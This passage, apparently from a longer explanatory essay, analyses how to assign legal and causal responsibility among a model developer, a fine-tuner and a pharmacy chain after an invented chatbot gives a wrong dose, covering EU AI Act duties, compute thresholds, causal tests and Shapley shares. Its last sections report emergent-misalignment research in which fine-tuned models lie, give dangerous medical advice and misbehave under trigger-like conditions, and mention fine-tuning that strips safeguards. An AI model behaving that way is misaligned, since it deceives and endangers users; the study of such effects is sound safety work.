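| Document the model, publish a training summary, adopt a copyright policy | Model provider | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | System provider | In force since August 2026 |
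| Manage risk, reach and declare a level of accuracy, have the system assessed | Provider of a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Follow instructions, keep logs, assign human oversight | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same two dates |
| Cooperate and make written agreements under Article 25 | Providers and suppliers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

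*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If the customer received the wrong dose this month, the AI Act therefore required the chain to make clear that no human was answering her, but the high-risk rules did not require it to have a human check the answer. Even the developer's duty to document its model might not apply until next August, if the model is old enough.

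The chain still has duties about doses, but they must come from negligence law, the rules of the pharmacy profession or a contract. A lawyer for the customer might also cite the published high-risk rules as evidence of good practice, but because lawmakers deliberately postponed those rules, they are weak support for a claim that the chain should already have been following them.

### The one-third threshold

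Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model, such as by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model if the change is significant enough. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) specifies that there must be a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one-third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

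A rough calculation shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment the model processes, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Suppose the developer's model has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion fragments:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

One-third of this is 2.4 × 10^23. (The guidelines' eight reference models, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23, so the example is only a little larger than those.) The fine-tuner has 10,000 medical conversations of about 500 fragments each and runs through them three times, which makes 15 million fragments:

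6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP

That is one-millionth of the original compute. To cross the threshold in the same way, the fine-tuner would need more than 3 billion conversations.

Sometimes the fine-tuner can't do this calculation because the developer hasn't disclosed its compute. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the fine-tuner may then use one-third of 10^23 FLOP, the general threshold for general-purpose models, or one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the model has systemic risk. For the invented model, the ordinary fallback is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh of the true figure. The fine-tuner would therefore become a provider at a lower level of compute, although fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations would still fall short by a factor of more than 46,000.

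The test relies on compute, which measures the amount of training but is a poor guide to its effect. In experiments, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples has changed how models behave on subjects that the examples never mentioned. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points to fine-tuning that raises risk by removing a model's safeguards, yet uses far less compute than any plausible threshold. A company could also stop training just short of the line or restructure its training runs to use less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) adds *distillation*, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another and so acquires abilities that took someone else much more compute to develop.

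*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a report by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the alternative of measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two models' profiles of abilities or their answers to the same questions. Compute and quantity of data would be substitutes for such measurements. Direct measurement is the better approach for the pharmacy, because putting a few hundred questions about doses to the base model and the fine-tuned one would show whether the fine-tuner had changed anything that mattered. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the questions, whereas anyone with the training records can calculate compute.

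The Commission's one-third threshold is only an indication, and Orrick notes that other factors could make a smaller change significant. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third, though neither the threshold nor the FAQ binds a court.

Even if the fine-tuner had crossed the threshold, the customer would have gained little. A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the full set of safety duties applies only if the model has systemic risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines who must do certain paperwork. Being below it does not prove that a fine-tuner had no duty to test doses, because the guidelines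 interpret only the AI Act. The fine-tuner's contract and the law of negligence may still require the tests, and the EU Product Liability Directive has its own rules on who is liable for a modified product.

### Assigning tasks by knowledge and capability

The AI Act bases a company's duties on its legal role. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends dividing risk-management tasks according to each organisation's information and capability. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a voluntary guide written mainly for developers of the largest models. It adapts general risk-management guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and from an international standard. Under the profile, an organisation should take on a task if it has, or could develop, enough information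 and capability to do something useful about the risk, or if its information or capability is "substantially greater than others in the value chain". Barrett and colleagues recommend applying this principle at every other step of risk management.

In the pharmacy case, the developer knows most about the base model's general weaknesses, so it should test for them and pass on the results. It should also identify reasonably foreseeable uses, which for a general chatbot clearly include questions about medicines. Only the fine-tuner has the original model, the adapted model and the training conversations, so it is best placed to find out whether fine-tuning made the model less cautious. The chain should decide which answers need a human check, because it employs pharmacists and knows who its customers are.

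The principle handles ignorance better than a list of legal roles can. A chain that never learned how language models fail is not excused just because it lacked the capability, since it could have acquired it. Tasks can also overlap. If the fine-tuner and the chain could both have tested the doses, both should have, and neither is excused because the other could have done it. The overlap may be less safe than it sounds, because each company may assume the other has done the work. The guide is also voluntary, and every company judges its own capability.

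Reed and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but they keep the business using the system as the primary responsible party. That seems right for a pharmacy, which chose to give medical advice to the public, and it gives the customer one obvious company to approach. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies in the United States have sometimes passed risk management down to users with no practical control over the product. The chain can reasonably be given primary responsibility for having a pharmacist check answers, but it can't reasonably be given any responsibility for correcting weights on the developer's servers.

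### How engineers disown duties

Principles like these assume that people will recognise a task as theirs when they are well placed to do it. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) summarises a study of whether they do. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 people working on AI around the world, including data labellers, academic researchers, builders of software frameworks and models, and people making products for end users. They asked each person which ethical issues were within their ability and responsibility to address.

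The interviewees tended to disown problems elsewhere in the chain, and Widder and Nafus trace this to *modularity*. Software engineers build systems from standard parts that people can use without understanding how they work inside. This makes large systems possible, but it also splits up the knowledge needed to answer ethical questions. Someone who uses a ready-made dataset may not know how its makers collected it, and the makers may not know what it is for, so both find it hard to feel responsible for asking questions they can't answer. Cen and colleagues summarize the finding as people taking responsibility only for the components under their direct control. Widder and Nafus found that the division of labour, the rush to grow and a habit of ranking ethical tasks below the "real work" of building systems made the problem worse.

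Because the study relies on 27 interviews, it can explain how people come to think this way but not how common it is, and its evidence is what they said about their responsibilities, not what they did. It still exposes a weakness in assigning tasks by knowledge. If modular work keeps people ignorant, a rule that gives duties to whoever knows most will give few duties to anybody. Barrett and colleagues' principle therefore depends heavily on its clause about the *opportunity* to develop capability. The fine-tuner's engineers may not know that a pharmacy will use their model without supervision, but they could find out by asking.

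Some interviewees had got around the barriers by citing the company's concern for its customers as a reason to ask how those customers would use a product, or by relying on friendships with people in other parts of the chain. Widder and Nafus suggest dividing ethical tasks more explicitly, improving the interfaces between modules and between their makers, or looking for ways of working that don't depend on modular supply chains. The first two would cost the pharmacy's suppliers very little, but the third would mean giving up most of what makes it affordable to build on someone else's model.

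### When nobody had the duty

An investigator may read every contract and find that no company had the job of checking doses. The developer left medical testing to its customers. The fine-tuner promised a model that could discuss medicines, and the deployer assumed that a medical model had already been tested. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of how AI supply chains affect the people involved, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records and few shared standards let each company plausibly blame another.

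The argument that there was no breach is correct as far as contracts and the AI Act go. A company can't break a duty it did not have, and it is unfair to write new terms into its contracts after an injury. The argument is also a useful restraint on hindsight, but it doesn't settle a negligence claim, which depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same function.

The other response is that somebody had a moral duty to arrange the roles better, which Porter and colleagues' framework allows for. Ryan and colleagues cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about the "problem of many hands" in 1980, for the view that responsibility should be designed into organisations. The obvious objection is that when three separate companies are involved, nobody had the job of assigning the roles either, so the same gap in responsibility recurs one level up.

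The objection is serious for the developer, which may never have heard of the pharmacy, but much less so for the chain. Whoever decides to release a system to the public has the last chance to notice the gap, and can refuse to launch until somebody fills it. The chain could have asked its supplier one question and learned that nobody was checking doses. The developer and the fine-tuner had the smaller duty of stating plainly what they had not tested, because nobody else could have known.

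The two responses are compatible if they are about different events. Leaving this answer unchecked may not have breached any duty, because checking it was nobody's job. But the chain had decided to launch the service without finding out who was supposed to check its answers. That was a separate, earlier event, and the investigator should list it as a possible breach by the chain.

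## Causal responsibility: deciding who contributed and by how much

The chain's failure to find out who was checking doses matters to the customer's claim only if it contributed to her injury. The same is true of anything the developer or the fine-tuner neglected. Lawyers use two main tests to decide whether something contributed. Deciding how much it contributed is harder, and some philosophers think the question has no answer.

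### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually start with the *but-for* test, under which the defendant's act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it.

The test can be hard to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a sailor who drowns after someone has carelessly destroyed the boat's life preserver. Even if it had been there, the crew might not have thought to use it, or might not have thrown it in time or far enough. The missing pharmacist raises similar doubts. A single pharmacist who could read only 6 percent of the conversations would probably not have seen the wrong dose. But if the chain had held back every answer about doses until a pharmacist approved it, the customer would almost certainly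 have been safe. Whether the lack of a pharmacist was a but-for cause therefore depends on which check the investigator imagines in its place.

The test also counts too many things as causes. If the fine-tuner had delivered its model a year late, the customer would have had no service to ask, so the test treats the on-time delivery as a cause of her injury. Courts sometimes avoid such results by considering only the aspect of the conduct that made it careless, which for the fine-tuner would be its choice of examples rather than its delivery date.

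### When either layer would have produced the error

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the right dose was 5 milligrams, but the fine-tuner's examples repeatedly gave it as 50, and the chain's instructions to the model included a table with the same misprint. Either mistake alone would have led the service to give the dose as 50, so correcting only one would not have changed the answer. Neither mistake is therefore a but-for cause, and each company can use the other's carelessness to clear itself.

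Law students meet this problem as two fires that merge and burn down a house, each of them big enough to have done it alone. Judges have consistently refused to conclude that neither fire was a cause. In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that fits their refusal, building on earlier work by Hart and Honoré. Under the *NESS* test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome. For the fine-tuner's examples, the test runs as follows:

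1. Take the base model, the fine-tuner's examples and the customer's question, and leave out the chain's table. Together these were enough to produce the answer "50".
2. Remove the examples from that set. The base model would have given the right dose, so what remains is not enough.
3. The examples were therefore necessary to a sufficient set, and they count as a cause.

The same steps, with the table in place of the examples, make the chain's misprint a cause too.

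*Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that academics now generally accept the NESS test, as do a growing number of the courts that know of it. Wright is not a neutral source, and *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) describes decades of heated argument over the definition. However, Beckers also calls the but-for test "painfully inadequate" as a general account. Passing the NESS test implies little blame, because the customer's question passes it, and so does the base model, even though it had the dose right in this version of the story.

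The two tests also differ when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose the chain's software showed the model's answer only when a medicine was missing from the chain's table. The customer's medicine should have been missing, but a misprint had put its name beside another drug's dose of 50, and she read that figure. The model had also written 50, because of the fine-tuner's examples, but she never saw its answer. Without the misprint she would have read the model's 50, and with better examples she would still have read the table's, so neither company is a cause under the but-for test, again. Under the NESS test the chain alone is a cause, just as the law treats the fire that reached a house first as the cause of its destruction, and not a second fire that arrived after the house had burned down.

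Omissions are harder to handle, and much of what goes wrong in an AI supply chain is an omission. Suppose the fine-tuner was supposed to make the model flag doubtful doses, and the pharmacy chain was supposed to have a pharmacist read the flagged answers. Neither did. If only the fine-tuner had acted, nobody would have read the flags, and if only the pharmacy chain had acted, the pharmacist would have had no flagged answers to read. Read literally, the NESS test counts both omissions as causes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Anglo-American law neither party is usually liable, even where both had a duty to act. This seems a bad result for supply chains, since the customer has a weaker claim when two safeguards are neglected than when only one is.

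Neither test settles whether a later party's free choice, such as the chain's decision to launch, relieves the parties before it.

### Writing the causes down as equations

Verbal tests become unreliable once there are several layers, and computer scientists and philosophers increasingly use *structural causal models* instead. A model of this kind has variables for the things that could have been different and an equation showing how each variable depends on others. For the misprint, three variables are enough. F is 1 if the fine-tuner's examples contain the wrong dose, T is 1 if the chain's table does, and E is 1 if the customer reads it:

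E = F or T

The investigator works out what would have happened by setting a variable by hand and leaving the other equations unchanged. When F and T are both 1, setting only F to 0 leaves E at 1, so F fails the but-for test. Setting both to 0 makes E 0.

Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) applies this method to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same instant. The equation has the same form as the one above, and both assassins count as causes. Choosing the variables is most of the work. If one bullet arrives first and the victim falls out of the path of the other, the model needs extra variables for which bullet hit. Likewise, a model of the pharmacy service can't distinguish the two misprint stories without a variable for whose figure reached the customer's screen.

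Formalising the NESS test also exposes a flaw in it. Suppose the first assassin holds fire, and the second therefore hits and kills the victim. Linking the steps from no shot to no first hit, then to the second hit and the death, makes *not* shooting a cause of the death under the NESS test. Beckers fixes this by also requiring that some alternative action would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim by part of the same route, so holding fire is no longer a cause. The repaired test, called CNESS, still counts both assassins as causes when they fire together.

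Beckers holds that a party is morally responsible for an outcome only if it caused the outcome and believed that it could have made the outcome less likely. If nothing it did would have changed the odds, it must instead have believed that it could have made itself less likely to be the cause. This alternative covers members of a firing squad, each of whom could otherwise say that the prisoner was going to die anyway.

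### Counting the changes needed

So far a condition has either been a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to grade causes. A party's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party alone. If the party was not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

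They explain it with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote matters, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. In the first misprint story, the chain's table must change before the outcome depends on the fine-tuner's examples, so k is 1 and both companies have a degree of 1/2. If the wrong dose had needed a flaw in all three layers, each company would have had a degree of 1.

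Those three degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that the measure does not behave like a probability. In one example, a voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three both back the winner. The first has a degree of 1 and the second 1/2, because the second voter's three votes would matter if the first voter split the eight evenly. The measure is useful for showing how close a party came to being decisive, but oddly, a careless company's degree falls when another company is careless too.

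Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of 0 if nothing the doctor knew or should have known pointed to the danger.

### Dividing an error rate among three layers

To divide a contribution into shares, an investigator needs to know how the layers behave together. The figures below are invented, and measuring them for a real system is a separate technical problem. Each layer has two versions, the one the company supplied and a safer one it could have supplied. The developer could have trained its model to be more careful about doses. The fine-tuner could have had its examples reviewed, and the pharmacy chain could have written more cautious instructions, though still without employing a pharmacist. D, F and P stand for the layers that the developer, the fine-tuner and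 the chain actually supplied. A missing letter means that the safer version of that layer is used instead.

| Actual layers in use | Wrong doses per 1,000 chats |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D | 2 |
| F | 0 |
| P | 0 |
| D and F | 12 |
| D and P | 6 |
| F and P | 4 |
| D, F and P | 30 |

If we replace one layer of the original system at a time and add up the errors each change would have prevented, we count some errors more than once. A safer base model would have cut the errors from 30 to 4, preventing 26. Safer fine-tuning would have prevented 24, and safer instructions 18. These figures add up to 68, although there were only 30 errors, because the layers made each other worse and the same error could often have been prevented by replacing any one of two or three layers. If the developer took 26/30 of the responsibility, the fine-tuner 24/30 and the chain 18/30, their shares would total 227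 percent.

The opposite approach starts from a system with three safe layers and adds one actual layer at a time. The developer's layer then adds 2 errors and the others add none, which leaves 28 unexplained. Maxwell and Sober (2025), in *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect*, call these approaches "zeroing-out" and "adding-in". They discuss a woman who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer, and they prove when the two approaches rank smoking and asbestos in the same order. Here the developer ranks first under both approaches, but the fine-tuner and the chain differ only under zeroing-out.

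The *Shapley value* takes account of every stage between these extremes. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it began in economics, as a fair way to divide a surplus that several producers had created together. Imagine the actual layers replacing the safe ones in sequence, and record how many errors each adds when its turn comes. If the order is developer, fine-tuner, chain, the errors rise from 0 to 2, then to 12, then to 30, so the three layers add 2, 10 and 18. Since no order is more correct than another, repeat this for all six and take the average:

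| Order | D adds | F adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, F, P | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| D, P, F | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| F, D, P | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| F, P, D | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| P, D, F | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| P, F, D | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 62 | 44 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 12.33 | 10.33 | 7.33 |
| Share of the 30 errors | 41% | 34% | 24% |

Every row adds up to 30, so the averages do as well (the percentages fall one short because of rounding).

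There is an argument for using the Shapley value rather than another rule to set the shares. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) sets three conditions for dividing a group's blame. The shares must add up to the whole, they must not depend on what the parties are called, and if a party contributes at least as much to every combination in one case as in another, its share must not be smaller in the first case. The economist H. Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. Someone who cares less about reaching the full total could reject the first condition. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes a rule called average participation that never over-blames anyone but leaves some of the blame undistributed. That may suit a moral judgement, but it is not much use when somebody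 has to bear every part of a $1,000,000 loss.

The percentages are also relative. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns that Shapley shares are meant to compare parties within one model of a situation, not across models. A developer with a 41 percent share of 30 errors has contributed far more harm than one with a 90 percent share of two errors.

Another limitation is that the table describes a thousand chats, while the customer had only one. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting the effects of causes from identifying the causes of something that has already happened. We can still use the rates to estimate what caused her injury if we assume that the safer alternatives only remove errors and never introduce new ones. A safer base model would have prevented 26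 of the 30 errors, so there is an 87 percent chance that it would have prevented hers. The chance is 80 percent for safer fine-tuning and 60 percent for safer instructions. Each layer was therefore more likely than not a but-for cause of her injury. These percentages need not add up to 100, because the three possibilities overlap.

### The "safer alternative" contains a judgement about duty

The shares of 41, 34 and 24 percent depend on which safer alternatives the investigator chooses before measuring anything. In the table, the chain's safer alternative was a more cautious set of instructions. Suppose the investigator instead compares the chain's layer with a service in which a pharmacist approves every dose and catches every mistake. The actual system is unchanged and still makes 30 errors, but without P there are now none, so the figure for D falls from 2 to 0 and the figure for D and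 F from 12 to 0. Going through the six orders again gives totals of 58 for the developer, 52 for the fine-tuner and 70 for the chain.

| The chain's safer alternative | Developer | Fine-tuner | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious instructions, no pharmacist | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| A pharmacist approves every dose | 32% | 29% | 39% |

The chain's share has gone from the smallest to the largest. Which row is right depends on whether the chain should have had a pharmacist approve doses, and testing can't determine that.

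Imagining each company absent, rather than comparing its work with an alternative, doesn't help. If the service could not have existed without all three companies, removing any one removes every error, so the formula gives each exactly a third, whatever it did. The average product on the market can be identified factually, but choosing it as the standard is also a judgement about duty, because it treats average care as good enough.

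*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* builds a baseline of this kind into its measure of degree. The main part of the measure is the probability of the outcome given what the party did, minus its probability under the safest available action, both as the party judged them at the time. The developer's figure is 26 per 1,000 if it expected the other two companies to supply the layers they actually did, but only 2 per 1,000 if it reasonably expected them to use the safer alternatives. The figure also depends on which actions count as available. Never releasing a model would have been safer still, so a modeller who includes that option will get a higher figure for the developer than one who does not.

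The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the but-for test. The test removes the defendant's act without specifying what replaces it, so people can apply it only if they already agree on which imagined world to compare with the real one. For the pharmacy, the duties collected earlier can define that world, which is another reason to settle duties before causes. An investigator who uses them should state the alternative chosen for each layer and watch for double counting. If the chain's share is 39 percent because it should have had a pharmacist, raising the share again for not having one would count the same omission twice.

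### Whether causation has degrees at all

Some philosophers would reject any attempt to measure how much each party contributed. In *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, Sartorio gives the example of a bean dish flavoured with cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done, whereas nothing could have replaced the small amount of cilantro. The beans therefore come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to say which contributed more, and concludes that causal contributions don’t come in degrees.

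Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reach a similar conclusion and add that nobody needs degrees of causation. If one director's decisions cost a company $1,000,000 and another's cost it $100,000, the first caused more of the loss, and there is no need to call the first "more of a cause". If the second director was far more negligent, a court can take the negligence into account directly. The same is true of anything else that makes one party seem more of a cause, such as probability, necessity or effort. Calling one of these *the* degree of causation hides the others. In their own article, for example, one author might have had the idea, another put in the most hours and a third written most of the words.

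The wrong dose is a hard case for the first half of this argument because it was a single event that can't be divided into parts caused by each company. In such cases, Baron and colleagues recommend using the other graded facts. For the pharmacy, these would be the error rates and how careless each company was.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees need not be unique to be useful. Their evidence is mostly psychological. People grade causes readily and consistently, and in team contests their ratings closely follow a model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure. In an experiment about businesses dumping waste, participants rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, but were no less confident in their ratings, and some were completely certain that a particular business was a weak cause. This counts against Baron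 and colleagues' suggestion that people who give a middling rating are merely unsure whether something was a cause. The evidence shows that people think in degrees, but not that there is a correct degree to find. Illari and colleagues say they take no position on the metaphysics, and they agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility.

For the pharmacy, that agreement matters more than the dispute. Courts that divide damages use the strength of a party's causal connection as one factor alongside fault, so somebody will ask the investigator for a number. The Shapley shares are defensible if the investigator also reports the eight error rates and the three safer alternatives. A judge who thinks the chain should have had a pharmacist can then recalculate the shares.

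## Testing which layer produced the failure

The error rates behind those shares came from an invented table. In a real inquiry, investigators would have to measure them and also find out what went wrong in the one conversation that injured the customer. They can do both by running the service again with one layer changed and checking whether the wrong dose still appears.

### Replaying the customer's question

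For the pharmacy, the test would go like this:

1. Rebuild the service as it was that day.
2. Put the customer's messages to it word for word, many times over, and count the wrong doses.
3. Change one layer, leave the others alone, and repeat the same number of runs.
4. Change two layers together, in case they interact.
5. Do it all again with a sample of other customers' questions, if the inquiry needs general error rates.

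Each test needs many runs because a language model normally picks each word fragment partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a service gives the wrong dose 3 percent of the time, 100 runs have about a 5 percent chance of showing no errors. Comparing two versions takes even more runs. If their true error rates are 3 percent and 1.2 percent, 200 runs of each should produce on average about six errors and two, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 runs of each, the expected counts are 60 and 24, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

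Engineers already use a version of this method on AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the tester restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and reruns the system from there several times. The tester also does this with the original action, as a placebo. Some failed runs succeed when rerun unchanged, and without the placebo the tester would credit the new action with those successes.

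Suppose the rebuilt pharmacy service gives the wrong dose in 80 of 200 runs. Replacing the fine-tuned model with the base model cuts the count to 4. Keeping the fine-tuned model but replacing the pharmacy chain's instructions with plain ones cuts it to 10, and making both changes cuts it to 2. Neither the fine-tuning nor the instructions did much harm without the other, so the investigator should report an interaction between them. An investigator who had tried only one of the swaps would have blamed a single company.

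Some layers are easier to swap than others. Anyone can write new instructions. To test the fine-tuning, the investigator can go back to the base model or fine-tune it again on examples that an expert has reviewed. The base model is the hardest to swap because nothing runs without it. The investigator has to repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model, which will differ from the original in many ways besides the one under suspicion.

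| Layer to change | What the test needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original service) | Exact model version and settings; instructions, filters, database contents, full conversation | Developer or fine-tuner for the model; chain for the rest |
| Deployment | The original service, plus alternative instructions or filters | Chain |
| Fine-tuning | The original base model; for retraining, also the examples and training settings | Developer, or whoever downloaded the weights; fine-tuner |
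| Base model | A different base model, plus the fine-tuner's examples and settings | Developer; fine-tuner |

No company can fill in the whole table by itself. If the developer hosted the fine-tuning, the test needs its cooperation, even though the result may implicate it. Having an outside expert run the test on the developer's machines would be a reasonable compromise.

### Changing the fine-tuning

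Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly to study safety rather than to assign responsibility. In an early, influential study of now-obsolete models, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) tested whether a customer could accidentally weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst grade.

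| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, stayed the same in each comparison, so the deployment layer can't explain the change. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 19.7 percent, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

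The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can cause a model to lose caution even when nobody made an obvious mistake. But it measured willingness to obey harmful requests, and the pharmacy's customer made a harmless one. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, is closer to that case. It found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on text unrelated to programming made their code less secure, though the code worked as well as before or better. A fine-tuner who checked only that the programs ran would have missed the problem, and a medical fine-tuner who checks only that answers are clear and polite could miss a loss of caution in the same way.

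In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user that it was insecure. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. How often it happens depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team got a rate of 20 percent on eight questions selected after the fact for interesting behaviour, but 6 percent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

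The control conditions make this useful as evidence about layers. Betley's team trained a second copy of the model on secure code, and it did not go wrong in this way, so the programming work itself was not the cause. In another control, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the team found no broad misbehaviour there either. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered as well as the code, although the second control has since proved less clear-cut than it first appeared.

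*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison closest to the pharmacy case. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. GPT-4o models trained on the wrong answers misbehaved broadly, and those trained on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a fine-tuner's reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. However, the team measured malicious or illegal suggestions and did not test whether training on wrong advice in one area of medicine makes a model more likely to get doses wrong in another.

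A fair control matches the suspect data in everything except the suspected fault. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of several harmful datasets and changed only the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code. The misbehaviour fell by 52.5 percent on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a difference in length explained one of their own early results. About 40 good examples had seemed to cure a model trained on risky financial advice and to protect it when it was trained on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared once the team equalised the lengths. An investigator who retrains the pharmacy's model on reviewed examples should therefore keep their length and layout close to those of the originals, to avoid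 crediting the reviewers with what may be an effect of formatting.

### Changing the base model or the instructions

Repeating Betley's experiment on other models keeps the fine-tuning the same and changes the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with GPT-4o and 12 openly released models, training one version of each on the insecure code and another on the secure code. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one, because any fine-tuning can do some damage. GPT-4o was affected. Of the other 12, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, were affected in both training runs. A few others were affected in only one.

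*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, became less aligned after training on insecure code. The Qwen results don't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who also found the effect in models of that size (235 and 397 billion weights). Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a smaller model, with 14 billion weights, by using bad financial advice instead of code. It seems that the same examples can badly misalign one base model and barely affect another, and that no one yet has a reliable list of which models are vulnerable to which examples.

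The fine-tuner also chooses how long to train, not just what data to use. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in an open model, they could avoid it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90 percent of the task. It is therefore worth asking the fine-tuner for any copies of the model saved partway through training.

Dubiński and colleagues changed the third layer. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, the model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the usual test questions. When they added instructions to answer in a format resembling the training examples, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same instructions, a model trained on only one-fifth insecure code misbehaved in 22.3 percent of its answers. In another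 experiment, a fifth of the training data was harmful fish recipes. The model behaved well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but misbehaved in 8.7 percent of its answers when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

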